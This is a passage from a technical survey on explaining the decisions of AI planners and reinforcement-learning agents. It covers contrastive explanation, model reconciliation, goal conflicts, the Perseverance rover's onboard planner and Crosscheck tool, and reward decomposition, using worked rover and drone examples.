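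The approaches also need different information about the person. Krarup and colleagues' method doesn't require knowing what she believes. She only has to use the same names for actions and objects as the planner, and she can keep adding constraints until she is satisfied. The system doesn't detect whether she has understood the plan or has just given up.

Model reconciliation needs an estimate of the person's beliefs. Valmeekam and colleagues assume that the system has the person's model from the start and that both have the same starting state and goals. This is easy to arrange in an experiment, where the researchers decide what to withhold from participants. At work, a plausible estimate might be the version of the model the operator trained on, but it would miss whatever she has forgotten or learned since.

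One way to handle the uncertainty is to consider several possible models of the person. Sarwar describes work by Sreedharan and colleagues, who look for explanations that suit every model. Such an explanation is likely to include things the person already knows. A foil also helps narrow the search because it shows what she thought was possible. However, several mistaken beliefs could lead to the same foil.

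Another way is to choose a plan that needs less explanation. Sarwar reports that Kulkarni and colleagues trained a model on plans that people had annotated, and used it to search for plans closer to what people expect. This still requires data about people's expectations, and the more familiar plan may be less efficient.

### When the planner is the one with the wrong facts

Model reconciliation, as defined above, corrects only the person's model, even when the planner's is wrong. If an engineer has repaired the rover's camera but nobody has updated the planner, the operator is right to object to the detour. An explanation that cites the broken camera would then persuade her to accept a worse plan.

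*Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) gives a logical account that covers this case. In machine learning, a counterfactual explanation for a rejected loan describes the smallest change to the application that would have led to approval. Belle extends the idea to sequences of actions. If a plan δ brings about an outcome φ, a counterfactual explanation is another plan, close to δ, after which φ is false. For a rover plan that ends without a photograph, the explanation is a similar plan that ends with one. The person names the outcome she expected without having to say which actions should change. Someone still has to define "close", perhaps by counting the steps that differ.

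Belle then widens the definition so that, when a plan fails to reach a goal, the explanation may be a different course of action or an extra piece of knowledge that would make the goal true. This requires a logic that separates facts from beliefs. [δ]φ means that φ is true after the plan, and [δ]Kφ means that the agent knows φ is true after the plan. If the first follows from the facts but the second doesn't, the agent is missing some knowledge. With the repaired camera, the short road would take the rover to the ridge, but the planner doesn't know this, so the useful correction is to tell it that the camera works.

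This account treats the user's knowledge as the truth, so the user can correct the agent or suggest actions to it. Belle covers agents that know only part of the truth as well as agents with false beliefs. The work is mathematical and includes no experiment, but it refers to existing planning methods that could generate the explanations. In practice, neither the planner nor the operator can be sure which of them is right about the camera until someone checks it, and the work leaves this problem open.

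### Plans for things that change continuously

The examples so far treat an action as a single step with a fixed cost. In a hybrid system, actions occur at particular moments while quantities such as speed or battery charge change continuously. Sarwar's doctoral thesis extends contrastive explanation to such systems. It covers eight types of question. Some, such as why an action didn't happen later, resemble those of Krarup and colleagues. Others are about why the plan doesn't repeat an action less often, take less time, have fewer steps or avoid a certain sequence of actions.

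In one example, a car must travel at least 30 units of distance within 50 units of time and come to a stop. In the planner's solution, the car accelerates for 1 unit of time, holds its speed until time 31, and then brakes to a halt at time 32. A user asks why it stops accelerating so early. The program adds the constraint that the car can't reduce its acceleration until after time 1 and runs the planner again. This time the car accelerates until time 2, holds its speed until time 16 and stops at time 18.

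The explanation lists the actions the two plans share, those the constraint added or removed, and the differences in duration and number of steps. It also gives the change in how long each continuous process runs, in this case 14 fewer units of driving. The user's suggestion was better, but even the second plan is far from the best, since a car that accelerated for 5.5 units and then braked for 5.5 would cover just over 30 units of distance in 11 units of time.

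A failure to find a plan is harder to interpret in these systems because no algorithm can determine whether a plan exists for every hybrid system. If the planner finds nothing after the user adds a constraint, her alternative may be impossible, or the planner may have missed a plan that exists. Sarwar uses a separate program to check which states the system can reach within a set limit. This program can rule out a plan up to that limit, but not beyond it.

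The thesis also applies model reconciliation to tasks that have no solution. For a warehouse robot, the program takes a route the person expects to work and checks it against the robot's model. It may find an obstacle the person didn't know about. The route may also be clear on the map but cross cells where the battery drains too quickly, and then the explanation has to include the rate of drain.

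### The price of an answer

Every contrastive question needs a new run of the planner. Krarup and colleagues tested this with 840 randomly generated questions about 12 planning problems, usually allowing three minutes for each. For each problem, the median increase in planning time was under four seconds. The planner failed to solve 86 of the restricted tasks in time.

The planner failed most often when a question required it to leave an action out (30 of 120 cases). People also asked this type of question most often. Twenty of the 30 failures came from two small problems about scheduling a space station crew, where it failed on every such question. Krarup and colleagues suspect that the short plans for these problems contained few actions the planner could do without. If so, the correct answer would be that the action is essential, but the planner running out of time doesn't prove that.

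Longer conversations also seem feasible. In another test, Krarup and colleagues added up to 12 constraints, one after another, to each of 30 problems. With all the constraints added, the planner could still solve 20 of the problems within five minutes.

Model reconciliation can take more computation because the program has to search among sets of corrections. Ten differences between the two models give 1,024 possible sets, and testing one may require a planning run. Valmeekam and colleagues offer a faster test for whether a foil has become impossible. Explanations found with this test are always valid but may contain more corrections than necessary.

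The problem is more serious when the planner's own plan isn't optimal, as with the car. In Krarup and colleagues' harder problems, many of the restricted tasks led to better plans than the original, even though the questions were random. One question about replacing an action cut a plan's duration from about 256 units to 171, while another of the same type nearly doubled the length of a different plan. Extra constraints can help because they steer the planner away from an unpromising part of its search.

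When the foil turns out to be better, there may be no good reason for the original choice, and the planner may never have evaluated the alternative. Even when the original plan is better, a comparison made afterwards shows that the choice was good, but not how the planner arrived at it. This hardly matters to an operator who can still change the plan, and finding a better plan is more useful to her than an explanation of the old one.

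Model reconciliation is riskier with a suboptimal plan, because its definition requires the plan to be optimal in the planner's model. Suppose a third road to the ridge uses only 50 units, and neither the planner's search nor the operator has found it. The correction about the front camera would still be true, but it would wrongly convince her that the 60-unit road was the best available.

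## Explaining why some objectives are left out

In the comparisons so far, both plans had to reach every goal, but often no plan can. A rover team may ask for more driving, drilling and photography than a day's battery charge can power, so the planner has to choose which goals to drop and how to reach the rest. Planning researchers call such tasks oversubscribed. An operator who asks about a dropped goal needs to know which of the other goals prevent it from being reached.

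### Goals that rule each other out

Suppose the rover has 10 units of energy. Driving to the ridge takes 5 units, drilling a core 4, taking an image 3, and sending stored data to a relay satellite 2. All four together would take 14.

A minimal conflict is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although a plan exists for the rest as soon as the operator drops any one of them. This task has two:

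- {drive, core, image}, which needs 12 units
- {drive, core, relay}, which needs 11 units

The set of all four goals is impossible too, but it isn't minimal, because dropping the image still leaves an impossible set.

Both conflicts contain the drive and the core. An operator who keeps those two has 1 unit of energy left, which is too little for either the image or the relay. If she gives up either the drive or the core, she can achieve the other three goals. Anyone could work this out by adding up the energy each goal needs, but addition is not enough when goals also compete for time, storage and daylight.

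Eifler (2025), in *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning*, uses minimal conflicts between goals to explain why a plan leaves some goals out. When a person asks why a plan doesn't achieve goal Q, the answer has the form "to satisfy Q you have to forgo A". In her main example, a rover could collect six data samples, but it has limited energy and storage. It can photograph a place only while the place is lit, and upload data only while a satellite is in range. The first plan delivers a soil sample from a rock and an X-ray image of some craters. A researcher asks why it doesn't include an image of a newly discovered icy area, and learns that the rover can't take that image if it also collects the rock sample. The team decides the ice matters more, so the next plan replaces the rock sample with the ice image and keeps the X-ray.

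Eifler prefers this back-and-forth to the usual approach, in which people state in advance how much each goal is worth and the planner maximizes the total value. People often can't give such numbers, and they may discover what they want only by looking at sample plans.

The goals can also describe how the rover should work. A team might want it to avoid a certain route, or never to take two images in a row because that can overheat the camera. Eifler treats such wishes as properties of the whole plan and expresses them in temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about the order of events. The program can then find conflicts between these wishes and the ordinary goals. For instance, it might find that the rover can only photograph a crater if it takes two images in a row.

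Few people can write temporal logic, so Eifler also tried to learn preferences from example plans that a user rates as good or bad. She tested this with ratings generated from hidden formulas instead of ratings from real users. The generated ratings are always consistent, so the method might do less well with people.

### Finding the conflicts and loosening them

Four goals can form 15 combinations, and twenty can form more than a million. A program can avoid planning for every combination because any subset of an achievable combination is also achievable, and any combination that includes conflicting goals is impossible.

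In the 10-unit example, the program could start with all four goals and find no plan. It could then try the four sets of three and find plans for two of them, {drive, image, relay} and {core, image, relay}. Every pair of goals except the drive and the core lies inside one of those two sets. One more planning run would show that the drive and the core also fit together. The program would then have found both minimal conflicts in six runs instead of 15.

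Some of Eifler's algorithms search through combinations of goals, while others search through the states the rover can reach. In her tests, finding all the minimal conflicts scaled about as well as oversubscription planning. Once the program has the full list of conflicts, it can look up why a goal is missing, whereas replanning with the person's constraint takes a new run for every question.

The researchers in Eifler's example may ask why they can't have both the ice image and the rock sample. To answer, the program looks for the smallest change to the rover's resources that would remove the conflict. The rover has 8 units of energy, and one more would allow both, as long as the researchers give up the other images and the soil sample from the ice.

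The same analysis of the four-goal task gives this result:

| Energy available | Minimal conflicts |
|---|---|
| 9 | {drive, core, image}, {drive, core, relay}, {drive, image, relay} |
| 10 | {drive, core, image}, {drive, core, relay} |
| 11 | {drive, core, image} |
| 12 or 13 | {drive, core, image, relay} |
| 14 | none |

With an eleventh unit, the operator could have the relay as well as the drive and the core. With a twelfth, she could have the image instead of the relay. A thirteenth would help only if she also had a fourteenth, which is useful to know before she asks for a longer recharge.

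Minimal conflicts are facts about the task, so they don't explain why a planner chose one possible set of goals over another. Suppose it chose the drive, the image and the relay. The operator can see that to get the core she must give up either the drive or both of the other goals, but not why the planner valued the drive more. Sometimes there is no conflict to report. If a plan includes only the core and the image, the relay would still fit, so by asking why it was left out, she has found a way to improve the plan.

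Eifler tested the framework with crowdworkers, 100 in each of three planning domains, and compared those who had access to the explanations with those who didn't. Those with explanations were better at identifying trade-offs, which she takes as a sign that they understood the task better. This is stronger evidence than the satisfaction ratings for plan comparisons in the previous section, because it shows what people could do with the explanations. However, crowdworkers have no stake in the result. Scientists competing for time on their own instruments may understand the conflict and still disagree about what to give up.

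### When objectives are a matter of degree

A route can be more or less slow, risky or annoying to other people, unlike a goal such as drilling the core, which a rover either achieves or doesn't. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd and colleagues explain choices among objectives that can be met to different degrees when the results of actions are uncertain. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model that gives the probability of each possible result of an action, along with its cost.

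Their example is a robot that drives through a building. It should arrive quickly, avoid collisions, and keep out of private areas where it would disturb people. At full speed it may hit obstacles, and the probability depends on how densely they stand. The planner combines the objectives into one expected cost:

cost = k₁ × travel time + k₂ × collisions + k₃ × intrusiveness

The weights k₁, k₂ and k₃ express how much each objective matters. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest weighted total, but a person in the corridor can't interpret that total. The explanation therefore gives the expected result for each objective separately, such as 10 minutes of travel and 0.8 collisions.

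Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so it must be explained differently. The designer has assigned penalty points to different areas, but "7 points of intrusiveness" would mean nothing to anyone else. The explanation instead describes how often each degree of intrusion is expected to occur, for example that the robot will be non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two.

The program then looks for alternatives to show the person. For one objective at a time, it sets a limit that would improve on the chosen policy and solves the planning problem again. It accepts only Pareto-optimal alternatives, meaning that no other policy would do better on one objective without doing worse on another. If an objective is already at its best possible value, the program just reports that in the explanation.

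A fixed template turns each comparison into words. It states what the alternative would improve and worsen, and by how much, along with the robot's judgment that the improvement is not worth the loss. In one case, the robot rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because it would lead to 0.4 more collisions on average.

The phrase "not worth it" only restates the robot's weights. If the two routes are equally intrusive, the robot's choice implies that it weights 0.4 collisions at least as heavily as a 5-minute delay, and so one collision at least as heavily as a 12.5-minute delay. A building manager who thinks a light bump matters about as much as a 5-minute delay would prefer the shorter route, and she can now see that the robot's weights differ from her own.

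If the program accepts the smallest possible improvement, it may produce an alternative that is almost identical to the robot's route and shows very little about the trade-off. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore let the designer set a larger target. They treat it as a soft limit, so the program can still offer a smaller improvement if no alternative reaches the target. They leave open how to choose the target, but suggest that it might come from the user's question.

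An alternative found in this way may be one that the planner could never have chosen. Suppose the robot has three routes:

| Route | Extra minutes | Private offices passed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 10 |
| Outer corridor | 10 | 0 |
| Mixed | 6 | 6 |

No choice of weights gives the mixed route the lowest weighted total. For example, if a minute and an office each have a weight of 1, the routes total 10, 10 and 12, and any change in the weights lowers the total of one of the first two further relative to the mixed route's. But the mixed route is Pareto-optimal, so it can appear in an explanation of why the robot took the direct route. A user who likes the compromise can't get it by adjusting the weights and would have to set a limit on the number of offices instead.

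To test the explanations, Sukkerd and colleagues gave participants a hypothetical user's preferences and asked whether the robot's route was the best one available for that user. The explanations significantly improved participants' ability to judge this correctly and their confidence in their judgements. The task is close to what an operator does when she approves a plan, but it was probably easier in one respect, because participants received a set of preferences and didn't have to work out their own.

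### How Perseverance's planner drops an activity

The planner on the Perseverance rover fills the day in order of priority, without going back, and makes no such comparison. In the design that Agrawal and colleagues describe, the priorities start from rules of thumb and a separate procedure adjusts them to produce better schedules, so an activity's priority is a weak guide to its scientific value.

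The planner uses this simple method because the rover's computer has limited computing power. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) puts the computer's speed at about 133 million instructions per second, which the planner has to share with other critical software. Because the planner never reconsiders a placement, it can finish a schedule in an estimated 30 seconds or less.

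The Onboard Planner is the flight part of the larger Simple Planner system. On Earth, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) runs Copilot, a scheduler that uses the same basic algorithm. Copilot would have time to search more widely, but it is meant to help the team predict what the rover will do. The team enters activities and constraints in the planning tool COCPIT and uses Crosscheck to find out why an activity didn't fit.

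Suppose the scheduler takes the goals in the four-goal task in the order drive, image, relay, core. The first three use all 10 units, so the core fails. Crosscheck then tries the core after only the drive and the image, but it still fails because drive, image and core together would need 12 units. Next, Crosscheck tries the core after only the drive, and the core fits. The earliest failing step is therefore the one after the image.

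An operator who sees this may remove the image expecting to get her core, but the drive, the relay and the core together need 11 units. She learns that the relay is also in the way only after running the scheduler and consulting Crosscheck again. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that later activities can become relevant in this way after a change. From the two minimal conflicts, she would have seen at once that to get the core she must give up either the drive or both the image and the relay.

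For its own purpose, though, the halving search needs only about six or seven runs of the scheduler when 64 activities are ahead of the missing one.

An activity may need something that an earlier activity provides, such as a stowed drill. If Crosscheck tested the activity in a partial list without the stowing, the activity would seem to fail much too early in the search. Crosscheck therefore leaves out such a requirement until the partial list includes every higher-priority activity that could meet it.

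### Finding the constraints responsible

Once Crosscheck has found the failing step, it looks for the constraints that caused the failure. Each constraint allows the activity only at certain times. Crosscheck first checks whether any single constraint allows no time at all, then whether any pair has no allowed time in common, then any three, and so on until it finds the smallest set that leaves no time for the activity.

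Suppose a 30-minute photograph has three constraints:

| Constraint | Times it allows |
|---|---|
| Scientists want the light between 10:00 and 12:00 | 10:00–12:00 |
| The photograph must follow a drive that ends at 11:00 | after 11:00 |
| The camera can't run during a radio pass from 11:00 to 12:00 | before 11:00 and after 12:00 |

Any two of the constraints in the table leave enough time for the photograph. The light and the drive allow it between 11:00 and 12:00, the light and the radio pass between 10:00 and 11:00, and the drive and the radio pass after 12:00. All three together leave no time, so the smallest failing set contains all three, and relaxing any one of them would solve the problem.

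This is another minimal conflict, but among constraints on one activity instead of among goals. In the worst case, each additional type of constraint doubles the number of sets to check. Agrawal and colleagues check seven types at this stage, and in realistic plans they never found a smallest failing set with more than three members. Part of the reason is that if each constraint allowed just one unbroken stretch of time, any group with no time in common would contain a pair that already conflicted. A smallest failing set can have more than two members only when a constraint leaves gaps in the time it allows, as the radio pass does.

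Some activities have a suitable time but cannot be scheduled because there is too little power, because of heating, or because the rover would have to wake for too short a period. For these activities, Crosscheck reports why each time the scheduler tried did not work. Everything earlier in the day drains the battery, so blaming one activity for an energy shortage would be misleading. Crosscheck instead lists all the energy users up to a chosen moment, largest first.

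In one of the lists that Agrawal and colleagues reproduce, preheating for the wheels, arm and camera mast accounts for about 96% of the energy, while the computing tasks use almost none. An operator who looked only at the requested activities would miss this, because the scheduler adds the preheating itself. The list can also mislead because it includes activities from before the battery was last full, which can't have contributed to a later shortage. In 2020, removing them was still future work.

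Crosscheck identifies the constraints that someone could relax but leaves the team to choose among them. The scientists might accept different light, for example, but nobody is likely to change what the camera can do during a radio pass. The 2020 paper describes this as guidance and lists explicit suggestions for changing the constraints as future work. Eifler's method goes further by calculating how much extra energy or time would be enough.

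While developing Crosscheck, its designers held weekly sessions in which the science planners built plans and diagnosed failures. The feedback was positive, and in most cases planners could tell what to change just from the notes attached to the failed activity. They had more trouble with terms such as "valid intervals", meaning the times a constraint allows, and they needed to know that the scheduler works in order of priority before they could understand everything on the screen. These are the designers' impressions from the sessions, and the designers didn't compare planners who had Crosscheck with planners who didn't.

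### How the team came to rely on the planner

Between December 2024 and March 2025, JPL engineers gave a series of talks on deploying the system. Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025) report in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* that agreeing on the new process and earning people's trust were often harder than the development work. On earlier missions, the team on Earth set the time of each activity, but now the rover could reschedule activities after the team had sent the plan.

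JPL introduced the change in stages, an approach that *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) calls "crawl, walk, run". In the first test on Mars, the planner controlled the rover for about 30 minutes and ran only dummy activities, which moved no mechanisms. By the third test, it ran a full day of real work. More than 150 staff took part in a seven-session training course, and a planner specialist worked alongside the operations team for about six months after the October 2023 launch.

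Even after the launch, the planner had little freedom. It could start activities early or late and let the rover sleep in the gaps, but it had to keep them in the order the team had chosen. Connell and colleagues report that the ground software at first added constraints to every plan to enforce this order and limit how far activities could shift. This took extra work and gave up some of the benefit, but the planner did fewer things that needed explaining. Later the team allowed it to reorder activities and to add optional ones if time and energy remained.

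Scientists worried that the new system might harm their observations. The team told them that they still decided what each activity contained and when it could happen, while the planner only adjusted the timing. According to Waldram, trust came once operators were used to writing constraints, developers had checked that the software applied them correctly, and the energy savings had become visible. He sums up the operators' view as "this thing works and it's better than what we had before".

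By 29 January 2025, the planner had run 257 plans covering 429 sols. Of the mission's 159 anomaly reports since the launch, 25 involved the new system, and none had forced the team to abandon it. Chien reports that the total had risen to 384 plans over 656 sols by 25 September 2025. This record is good evidence that people rely on the planner, but much weaker evidence about the role of explanation, because training, gradual deployment and the planner's success could account for most of their trust.

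In *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) report that the rover's timing was difficult to understand. Experienced operators expected it to choose times that would save heating or let it sleep longer, but about nine times out of ten it starts an activity as early as the team has allowed, even if this wastes energy. If an operator sees the rover heating its arm on a cold morning and asks why, the correct explanation of the timing may be that nothing prevented the rover from starting then. Looking for a longer-term purpose would mislead her. The team trained people to expect this behaviour and gave them an automated way to choose more efficient times on the ground.

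Some activities on Mars are dropped for reasons that are even harder to see. Preheating can delay the start of an activity until it no longer fits its time window, even though the scientists would have been happy with a slightly different time. Hazelrig and colleagues call these "nuisance dropped" activities. They found it impractical to teach the whole operations team how the flight software handles them, and preferred to solve the problem automatically. Chien describes a remedy in which the software adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes before any heated activity with less than 15 minutes of flexibility, so that the rover wakes and begins heating in time. This uses some energy but prevents a failure that few people could have diagnosed.

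### An explanation on Earth for a decision on Mars

Crosscheck explains the schedule that Copilot makes on Earth. The rover makes its own schedule using its actual charge and temperatures, and revises it during the day. An accurate explanation of Copilot's schedule can therefore be wrong about the rover's.

The ground model is cautious and often predicts that no energy will remain for optional activities. Hazelrig and colleagues report that these activities tend to run anyway, because the rover usually has more energy than the model predicts. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of optional activities had run successfully. An operator who took the ground model's "insufficient energy" as a forecast would therefore usually be wrong.

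The models are part of the problem. At the time of the talks, the mission was using three power models that engineers had not reconciled. Operators could not see some of the heating workarounds, so the rover could seem to violate the laws of physics.

Engineers need the rover's own records to find out why it dropped an activity on a particular day. The planner sends back a summary of each schedule with the state of every activity, but a full account of its reasoning would take up too much of the limited radio link. Reich and Chien describe a diagnostic program that runs the planner's code again on Earth from the conditions recorded on the rover. It reconstructs each scheduling step, along with the planner's estimates of available energy and power. The reconstruction explains the onboard decision faithfully, provided that the code and starting conditions match those on Mars.

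### From the day's constraints to the campaign's aims

Scientists also want to know how leaving out an activity affects a science campaign, which may last for weeks. If the rover skips an image of an outcrop, it might take the same image the next day with no loss, or it might have driven away by then, and the scientists would have lost their only chance to decide where to drill.

Crosscheck's answers cover only the constraints in the current plan, such as a time window or the minimum charge. The campaign appears elsewhere in the mission's software. Deliz, Connell and colleagues explain in *COCPIT* that the planning tool has a place for the scientific intent of each activity. The team also uses the tool to keep a look-ahead plan for the next three to five sols, partly to check the mission's progress on its campaigns.

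The information needed for a fuller explanation therefore exists, but JPL's talks describe no tool that traces a dropped activity to the campaign it served. People apparently make that connection themselves when they prepare the next plan. Hazelrig and colleagues mention that engineers built longer-term modelling into the system and later removed it from the project's scope.

The gap matters because the energy used in one day can affect a whole campaign. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 General Overview* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) reports that attempts to collect a rock sample failed on sols 942 and 947. Each time, the planner switched the rover off early and saved about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40% of the battery's charge. This let the team try again on the next sol instead of spending it recharging. If a scientist had asked on one of those evenings why the rover was asleep rather than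 taking pictures, the most useful answer would have been that saving energy would allow another attempt at the sample. The planner, however, let the rover sleep because its work had ended early, not to enable that attempt. People on Earth decided to use the saved energy that way.

*Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) proposes tools that would make the connection explicit. One records how the mission's scientific questions lead to campaigns and then to measurable requirements, such as the number and quality of observations a campaign needs. It also records alternative ways to answer the same question. Another simulates a proposed plan many times and compares the campaign's chance of success with its chance under a baseline plan.

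With such tools, the explanation for a missing image could include how its absence affects the campaign. Suppose a campaign needs three images of an outcrop and has five opportunities left. Losing one opportunity might lower the chance of success only slightly, but losing three would make success impossible. The scientists could then decide whether to widen a time window or go without the image.

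Castano and colleagues note that most missions measure progress against such goals largely informally. Before software could follow the links from an activity to a campaign, people would have to write down what counts as progress. The researchers tested mockups of the tools with spacecraft operators in a simulated tour of Neptune and its moon Triton over several days. They report that operators could command the simulated spacecraft effectively and interpret its decisions with confidence. Because the simulation tested the whole way of working, it doesn't show how much the links to campaigns contributed.

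### Checking a route that a language model proposed

JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives in December 2025 for which vision-language models chose the waypoints that human drivers normally select. The models, which process both images and text, were from Anthropic's Claude family. They analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous route.

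To make sure the commands were fully compatible with the flight software, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover before sending them to Mars. They checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the values that the rover would report about its own state. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

This check gave the engineers reason to approve the commands without an explanation of how the models had chosen the route. But a geologist could not learn from it why the rover had passed to the left of an outcrop instead of the right. The simulation could show that the left-hand route was safe. To find out whether the right-hand route was unsafe, longer or just not evaluated by the models, someone would have to plan that route too and compare the two.

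## Explaining a learned agent by the rewards it expects and when

A learned agent usually has values rather than stated goals or a list of steps with causal links between them. Most methods for explaining its actions try to work out what each value consists of.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly along an upper or a lower route. The upper route ends at a treasure chest worth 4 points. The lower one passes four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, flying up has a value of 3.26 and flying down a value of 3.52, so the drone flies down. The two values are close, but they come from very different futures:

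| Discounted reward at step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Without discounting, both routes are worth 4 points. The drone prefers the coins only because three of them arrive before the chest would. An operator who cares only about the final score could see from the table, but not from the two values alone, that either route would do or that the discount factor needs changing.

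### Splitting a value by kind of reward

Designers often build a reward by adding up several quantities. For an agent that plays the strategy game Dota 2, the reward combines more than ten, including kills, deaths and wealth. The agent normally receives only the total. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give it each kind of reward separately, so that it learns a value for each kind:

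Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₖ(s, a)

Here Q₁(s, a) is the discounted total of the first kind of reward that the agent expects after taking action a in state s, and so on for the other kinds. The agent still chooses the action with the highest sum of these values. To explain why it prefers one action to another, a program takes each kind of reward, subtracts the rejected action's value from the chosen action's, and draws the differences as bars.

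Suppose a rover's designers reward it for six things, and it has to choose between sleeping through the afternoon and working through it.

| Kind of reward | Value of sleeping minus value of working |
|---|---|
| Rock sample | +30 |
| Battery health | +12 |
| Free storage | +5 |
| Photographs | −20 |
| Distance driven | −15 |
| Weather readings | −3 |

The advantages of sleeping add up to 47 and the disadvantages to 38, so the rover sleeps. An operator can take in six bars but not thirty, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation. Its core is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. A program finds this set by adding up advantages, largest first, until the sum passes 38. The sample alone gives 30, and the sample and battery together give 42, so the program can leave out the storage.

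The operator might then ask why the sample isn't reason enough by itself. To answer, the program removes the smallest advantage, the battery, which leaves the sample's 30. It then looks for the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than 30. The lost photographs and distance total 35. She learns that the rover sleeps for both the sample and the battery, because the lost photographs and distance would outweigh the sample alone.

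The bars also show how close the decision was. If the designers made photographs worth 50% more, the disadvantages would rise to 48. The rover would then work through the afternoon, provided its later behaviour stayed the same.

All this depends on having the right value for each kind of reward. A simple earlier method called HRA learns the wrong values because it applies the ordinary Q-learning rule to each kind of reward separately. It therefore calculates each value as if the agent will next choose the action that is best for that kind of reward alone.

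Juozapaitis and colleagues trained such an agent in a small grid with cliffs, gold and treasure. It got stuck in the cell directly below a treasure worth 15. Moving up would have collected the treasure and ended the episode, but the agent kept moving right, into a wall, until time ran out. The separate values explained this behaviour. The treasure value was calculated as if the agent would take the treasure on its next move, and the gold value as if it would fetch some gold. The agent added these values as if it could make both moves at once, so any action that kept the episode going had a higher total than finishing it.

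The remedy is to update the values for every kind of reward using the same next action, the one with the highest total value. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that this rule leads to an optimal policy and the correct values for each kind of reward when the agent stores its values in a table. With simple neural networks in the grid world, where they could calculate the true values, the errors fell almost to zero.

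Another method, decomposed SARSA, avoids the contradiction but learns values for the agent's behavior in training, when it sometimes acts at random to explore. Engineers usually switch exploration off afterwards, so the values describe an agent that performs worse than the one in use.

This may explain a curious result in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), which tested reward bars on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game and tried to predict its choices at 14 decision points. After each choice, some saw bars for six kinds of reward, some saw saliency maps, some saw both and some saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

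According to eight descriptions, the agent seemed afraid of living too long, because it expected penalties it had no reason to expect. The agent was trained with decomposed SARSA and was still exploring 10% of the time at the end of training, so it may have expected to damage its allies by accident, as it had in training. If so, the bars accurately showed the agent's values but were misleading about how it would play after training.

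Only the participants who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly better than those who saw neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, people with reward bars did significantly better than people without them (p = 0.012), while the benefit of saliency maps was less certain (p = 0.086). The bars seem to help people describe an agent, although most people probably need to see the game situation alongside them.

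Reward decomposition requires a reward that is already a sum of meaningful parts. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) relaxes this requirement. The agent predicts several features of its future and computes its value from those predictions. A program estimates how much each feature contributes to a preference and selects a minimal sufficient set, as before. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends reward decomposition to actor-critic methods, which train both a policy and a value estimate. It is meant to help engineers find out why training has gone wrong. This is probably the easiest use to justify, since engineers know what each kind of reward means.

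### Splitting a value by time

For the drone, bars by kind of reward would separate the treasure from the coins but wouldn't show when either arrives. Towers and colleagues instead replace the single value with a list of N + 1 numbers, a method they call temporal reward decomposition:

[ E(r₀), γE(r₁), γ²E(r₂), …, γᴺ⁻¹E(rₙ₋₁), everything from step N onwards ]

(The subscript n is the same number as N.) The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, so the list adds up to the ordinary value. The agent can still choose actions by comparing the totals.

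To learn the list, the agent compares it after each step with a target, which it builds from the reward just received and the list for the best action in the next state. A reward that is three steps away now will be two steps away after the next move, so each number in the target comes from one place earlier in the next state's list. If q is the current list and q′ the next state's, training reduces the average square of these errors:

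- first entry: q₀ − r
- entries 1 to N − 1: qᵢ − γq′ᵢ₋₁
- last entry: qₙ − γ(q′ₙ₋₁ + q′ₙ)

For example, on the drone's lower route, the four coins are still ahead after one step, and the drone's list is [1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0]. The program multiplies these numbers by 0.95, shifts them one place to the right, merges the last two and puts the reward just received, 0, at the front. This gives [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81], the correct list for the start.

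Towers and colleagues also tried training the agent on the total alone, but its entries didn't converge to the right rewards. This isn't surprising, because many different lists add up to 3.52.

In tasks with hundreds or thousands of steps, listing a separate number for each step is impractical, so one entry can cover a group of steps instead. With two steps per entry, the drone's lower route becomes [0.95, 1.76, 0.81]. Six entries of five steps cover the same next 30 steps as thirty entries of one step, but they don't show exactly when a reward arrives within each group.

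Towers and colleagues applied the method to agents that had already learned to play three Atari games. They trained new agents to imitate the old ones while predicting lists of rewards, and repeated the comparisons of different list lengths and group sizes three times. None of the settings did significant harm to the agents' play. For one setting, with 25 single-step entries and a single training run, they give the final scores:

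| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

The retrained agents had extra training, so their higher scores don't show that predicting lists improves play. The scores do suggest that it does little harm to play, although training ran about 10% slower. A more important limitation for explanation is that the list describes the retrained agent. That agent acts on the sum of its list, so the list is a faithful account of its own choices, but the original agent might have expected different rewards in the same situation.

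In one Space Invaders position, the list showed that the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits the time it needs between shots. It gave high probabilities to rewards 6 and 15 steps ahead but spread its fourth expected reward over steps 30 to 40. The expected rewards can be read as probabilities here because training limited each reward to the range from −1 to 1, so an expected reward of 0.8 means roughly an 80% chance of receiving 1.

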